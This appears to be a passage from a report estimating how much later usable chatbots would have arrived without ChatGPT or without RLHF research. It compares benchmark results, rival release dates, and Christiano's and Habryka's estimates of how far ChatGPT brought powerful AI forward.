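Anthropic's model did about as well as TNLG v2 on most tests with a tenth as many parameters, though its factual knowledge was weaker. Liang and colleagues attributed its performance to training with human feedback, and described it as the first model in their comparison to use RLHF. But Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022) wrote in *Language Models are Changing AI* that the details of how Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned these models were not public. So the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

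The models' dates give a rough idea of the gap in months, which can't be calculated directly from the accuracy scores. On many of the tests, the next clear improvement after GPT-3 came with Anthropic's model in December 2021, roughly 18 months later. If other companies had needed another 18 months to match text-davinci-002, which came out in March 2022, they would have done so in September 2023, about ten months after ChatGPT.

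Ten months is probably too long. The Stanford researchers had no access to LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and they expected PaLM and Gopher to be quite accurate. If one of Google's or DeepMind's base models was already as good as OpenAI's, the technical gap could have been close to zero. The 18-month figure also rests on a single case of catching up, so zero to ten months is only a loose estimate.

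### Why test scores say little about conversation

The Stanford tests measured accuracy on tasks such as answering questions and classifying text. Each prompt usually contained five solved examples, whereas someone chatting with a model supplies none. Solved examples help a base model answer a question instead of adding more questions, so they hide one of the main benefits of fine-tuning. TNLG v2 came second without being fine-tuned to act as an assistant.

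Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. On a test of choosing how a passage continues, OPT scored 79.1% when given each option separately but 30.2%, barely better than guessing, when given them all together after five examples. Typos and similar changes lowered TNLG v2's score on questions about stories from 72.6% to 38.9%. A company with a model like that would have had a lot of work to do before opening it to the public, because users make typos.

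Liang and colleagues tested the models only in English and said they had not measured user experience. Another Stanford project, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), collected 1,015 records of people using language models for five tasks, including conversation and question answering. A model that did worst on ordinary tests sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people worked with it. So a company whose model ranked below text-davinci-002 might have been closer to a good chatbot than the model's score suggests, or further away.

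### When rivals released their chatbots

Anthropic announced Claude on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT's release (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude*, 2023). Google began letting people use Bard on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release (Hsiao and Collins, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, 2023). Microsoft had added a chatbot to Bing in February, but it ran on an OpenAI model, so it doesn't show how quickly another company could have built one.

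Neither release was as open as ChatGPT's. Google started with a waitlist in the United States and Britain. Anthropic offered Claude through a chat interface and an API, after testing it for a few months with partners that included Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude, an AI assistant trained by an AI* reported that these partners had built it into their products in the preceding weeks. The gap is shorter than 104 days if Claude's use in those products counts as a release, and longer if a release means free access for everyone.

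These dates don't reliably show what would have happened without ChatGPT, because ChatGPT made its rivals hurry. O'Brien noted that CNBC had reported on a memo in which Google made responding to ChatGPT a priority for an AI team. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, described Bard as Google's attempt to counter Microsoft's early lead. Microsoft had gained that lead with OpenAI's technology. Google would have had much less reason to rush without ChatGPT, and Anthropic had been holding Claude back partly to avoid starting a race, so both companies would probably have released their chatbots later than March 2023.

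Even without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have drawn the same public attention. OpenAI released it on the same day as Claude (Willison 2023). If OpenAI had given GPT-4 a chat window, the public would have discovered chatbots about 15 weeks later than it did, through OpenAI rather than a competitor. The launch might have gone less smoothly, because OpenAI would not have had several months of feedback from ChatGPT's users.

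### Published estimates in weeks and dollars

Christiano and Oliver Habryka both estimated effects on the arrival of powerful AI. They did not estimate the delay to the first usable chatbot.

| Who made the estimate | What had the effect | How much sooner powerful AI comes |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
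| Habryka | ChatGPT and the investment it caused | 8 to 16 weeks |

Christiano's estimate of a few days comes from a footnote he added long after writing the rest of his essay. He guessed "wildly" that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period. Three tenths of a percent of three years is about three days. The estimate leaves out most of his colleagues' work, so it is too low for OpenAI's RLHF research as a whole. He added that bringing forward a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week would not do major harm, and might even be good.

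The larger estimates came from an argument about how much ChatGPT had increased investment in AI. Habryka thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that its total effect was like an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised OpenAI's valuation by that much, and thought it more sensible to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how long.

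Habryka and Christiano had partly misunderstood each other. Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft, which he guessed totaled $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Ten billion dollars would be 2% to 5% of that, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks.

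Habryka's estimate was higher because he thought much of the new money would go directly into building powerful AI. He counted that money three to five times as heavily as ordinary AI investment, which would turn Christiano's one to two weeks into three to ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, which raised his average further.

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated. If each of four large technology companies spent $50 billion, with two dollars of equipment for every dollar of salary and salaries of $300,000, each could hire about 55,000 people for AI. That seemed too many for companies with one or two hundred thousand employees, so the commenter suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined. A smaller total makes ChatGPT's effect larger, provided ChatGPT's $10 billion stays the same. If $50 billion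 were the whole total, the $10 billion would be a fifth of it, or eight weeks or more on Christiano's conversion from money to time, which is within Habryka's range.

Christiano had also objected that too many other causes could claim effects as large as ChatGPT's. He later pointed out a weakness in this objection. When independent causes act together, their variances add up, and variance is the square of the typical effect. Suppose that annual investment typically varies by 100 billion dollars, and that 100 independent causes each move it up or down by ten billion:

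$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

All hundred causes are possible together, even though their effects would total 1,000 billion if they all acted in the same direction. Habryka's figure of ten billion for ChatGPT is therefore compatible with many other causes of the same size.

If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement 15 weeks after ChatGPT did, Christiano's range means that each week of earlier excitement brought powerful AI forward by about half a day to two days, and Habryka's range means about four to seven and a half days. The effect could exceed seven days per week only if ChatGPT's release changed something permanently, for example by starting a race that GPT-4 would not have started.

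### A range for each counterfactual

Nobody in the discussion estimated the delay to the first usable chatbot. The ranges below are this report's own rough estimates. They start from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and depend on the assumptions used.

**If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT**, a similar chatbot would have arrived one to six months later, assuming that text-davinci-003 was still available through the API, that OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a chat window in about March 2023, and that no other company was in a hurry. The most likely delay is three and a half months. It could have been as short as a month if a start-up had put text-davinci-003 in its own chat window, which John Schulman thought would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. However, the start-up would have had to pay OpenAI for every answer, so it could hardly have offered the service free to millions. The six-month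 limit allows for a later GPT-4 launch.

If OpenAI had never released a chatbot, the public would have had to wait for another company to do so. The delay would have included the technical gap of up to ten months and the time a cautious company would take to approve a launch, so a year or more is plausible.

**OpenAI does no RLHF research: three to eighteen months.** The assumptions here are:

- OpenAI's base models arrive on the same dates.
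- OpenAI still trains models on written demonstrations, as it did for its first instruction-following product.
- Anthropic has no RLHF chatbot for OpenAI to hear rumors about, so OpenAI has no reason to launch before GPT-4 is ready.
- If supervised training is good enough, perhaps after several rounds of editing the model's own answers, a chatbot appears between March and June 2023.
- If it isn't, OpenAI or another laboratory finds this out in early 2023 and needs 12 to 15 months to develop RLHF or something equally good.

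The figure of 12 to 15 months is a guess based on two cases. Geoffrey Irving's team at OpenAI started in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019, though that project was far from a product. Anthropic, founded in 2021, described its RLHF assistant in April 2022, but its researchers already knew the method. A new team would lack that experience but have better base models and tools than Irving's team.

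The delay could have been negative, meaning that chatbots would have come earlier, since OpenAI could have put text-davinci-002 in a chat window in spring 2022. The range excludes this possibility because OpenAI had the same option in reality and didn't take it.

**If nobody has RLHF, the delay is three to twenty-four months.** The low end is unchanged because a chatbot that doesn't need RLHF would arrive just as soon without it. If supervised training falls short, companies would have to rely on better base models, more corrections, stricter filters and limits on conversation length like the one Microsoft put on Bing. The high end comes from assuming that this would take until 18 to 24 months after ChatGPT's actual release. The resulting chatbot would probably also handle hostile users worse than ChatGPT did, so the delay alone understates the difference.

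For the two counterfactuals about RLHF, the average delay depends mostly on whether supervised training is enough:

$$D = p\,S + (1-p)\,F$$

- $D$ is the average delay in months.
- $p$ is the probability that supervised training is good enough for a public chatbot.
- $S$ is the delay if it is good enough. The middle of the three-to-six-month range is 4.5.
- $F$ is the delay if it isn't. The middle value is 16.5 months if only OpenAI's research is missing, and 21 months if nobody has RLHF.

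Someone who mostly agrees with Christiano might set $p$ at two thirds, and someone closer to Habryka might set it at one third:

| Counterfactual | Average delay, $p = 2/3$ | Average delay, $p = 1/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does no RLHF research | 8.5 months | 12.5 months |
| Nobody has RLHF | 10 months | 15.5 months |

Raising $p$ from one third to two thirds shortens the delay by at least four months. Assuming that nobody has RLHF, rather than that only OpenAI's research is missing, lengthens it by one and a half to three months. On these assumptions, the delay therefore depends more on whether supervised training is enough than on whether someone else would have developed RLHF.

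The weakest assumption is that the base models would have arrived on the same dates. It is reasonable if the only change is that OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT, because GPT-4 had finished its initial training three months before ChatGPT's release. It is much less certain if the change is that researchers don't work on RLHF from 2017 on. Some of them might have helped to build larger base models instead, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might then have come sooner.
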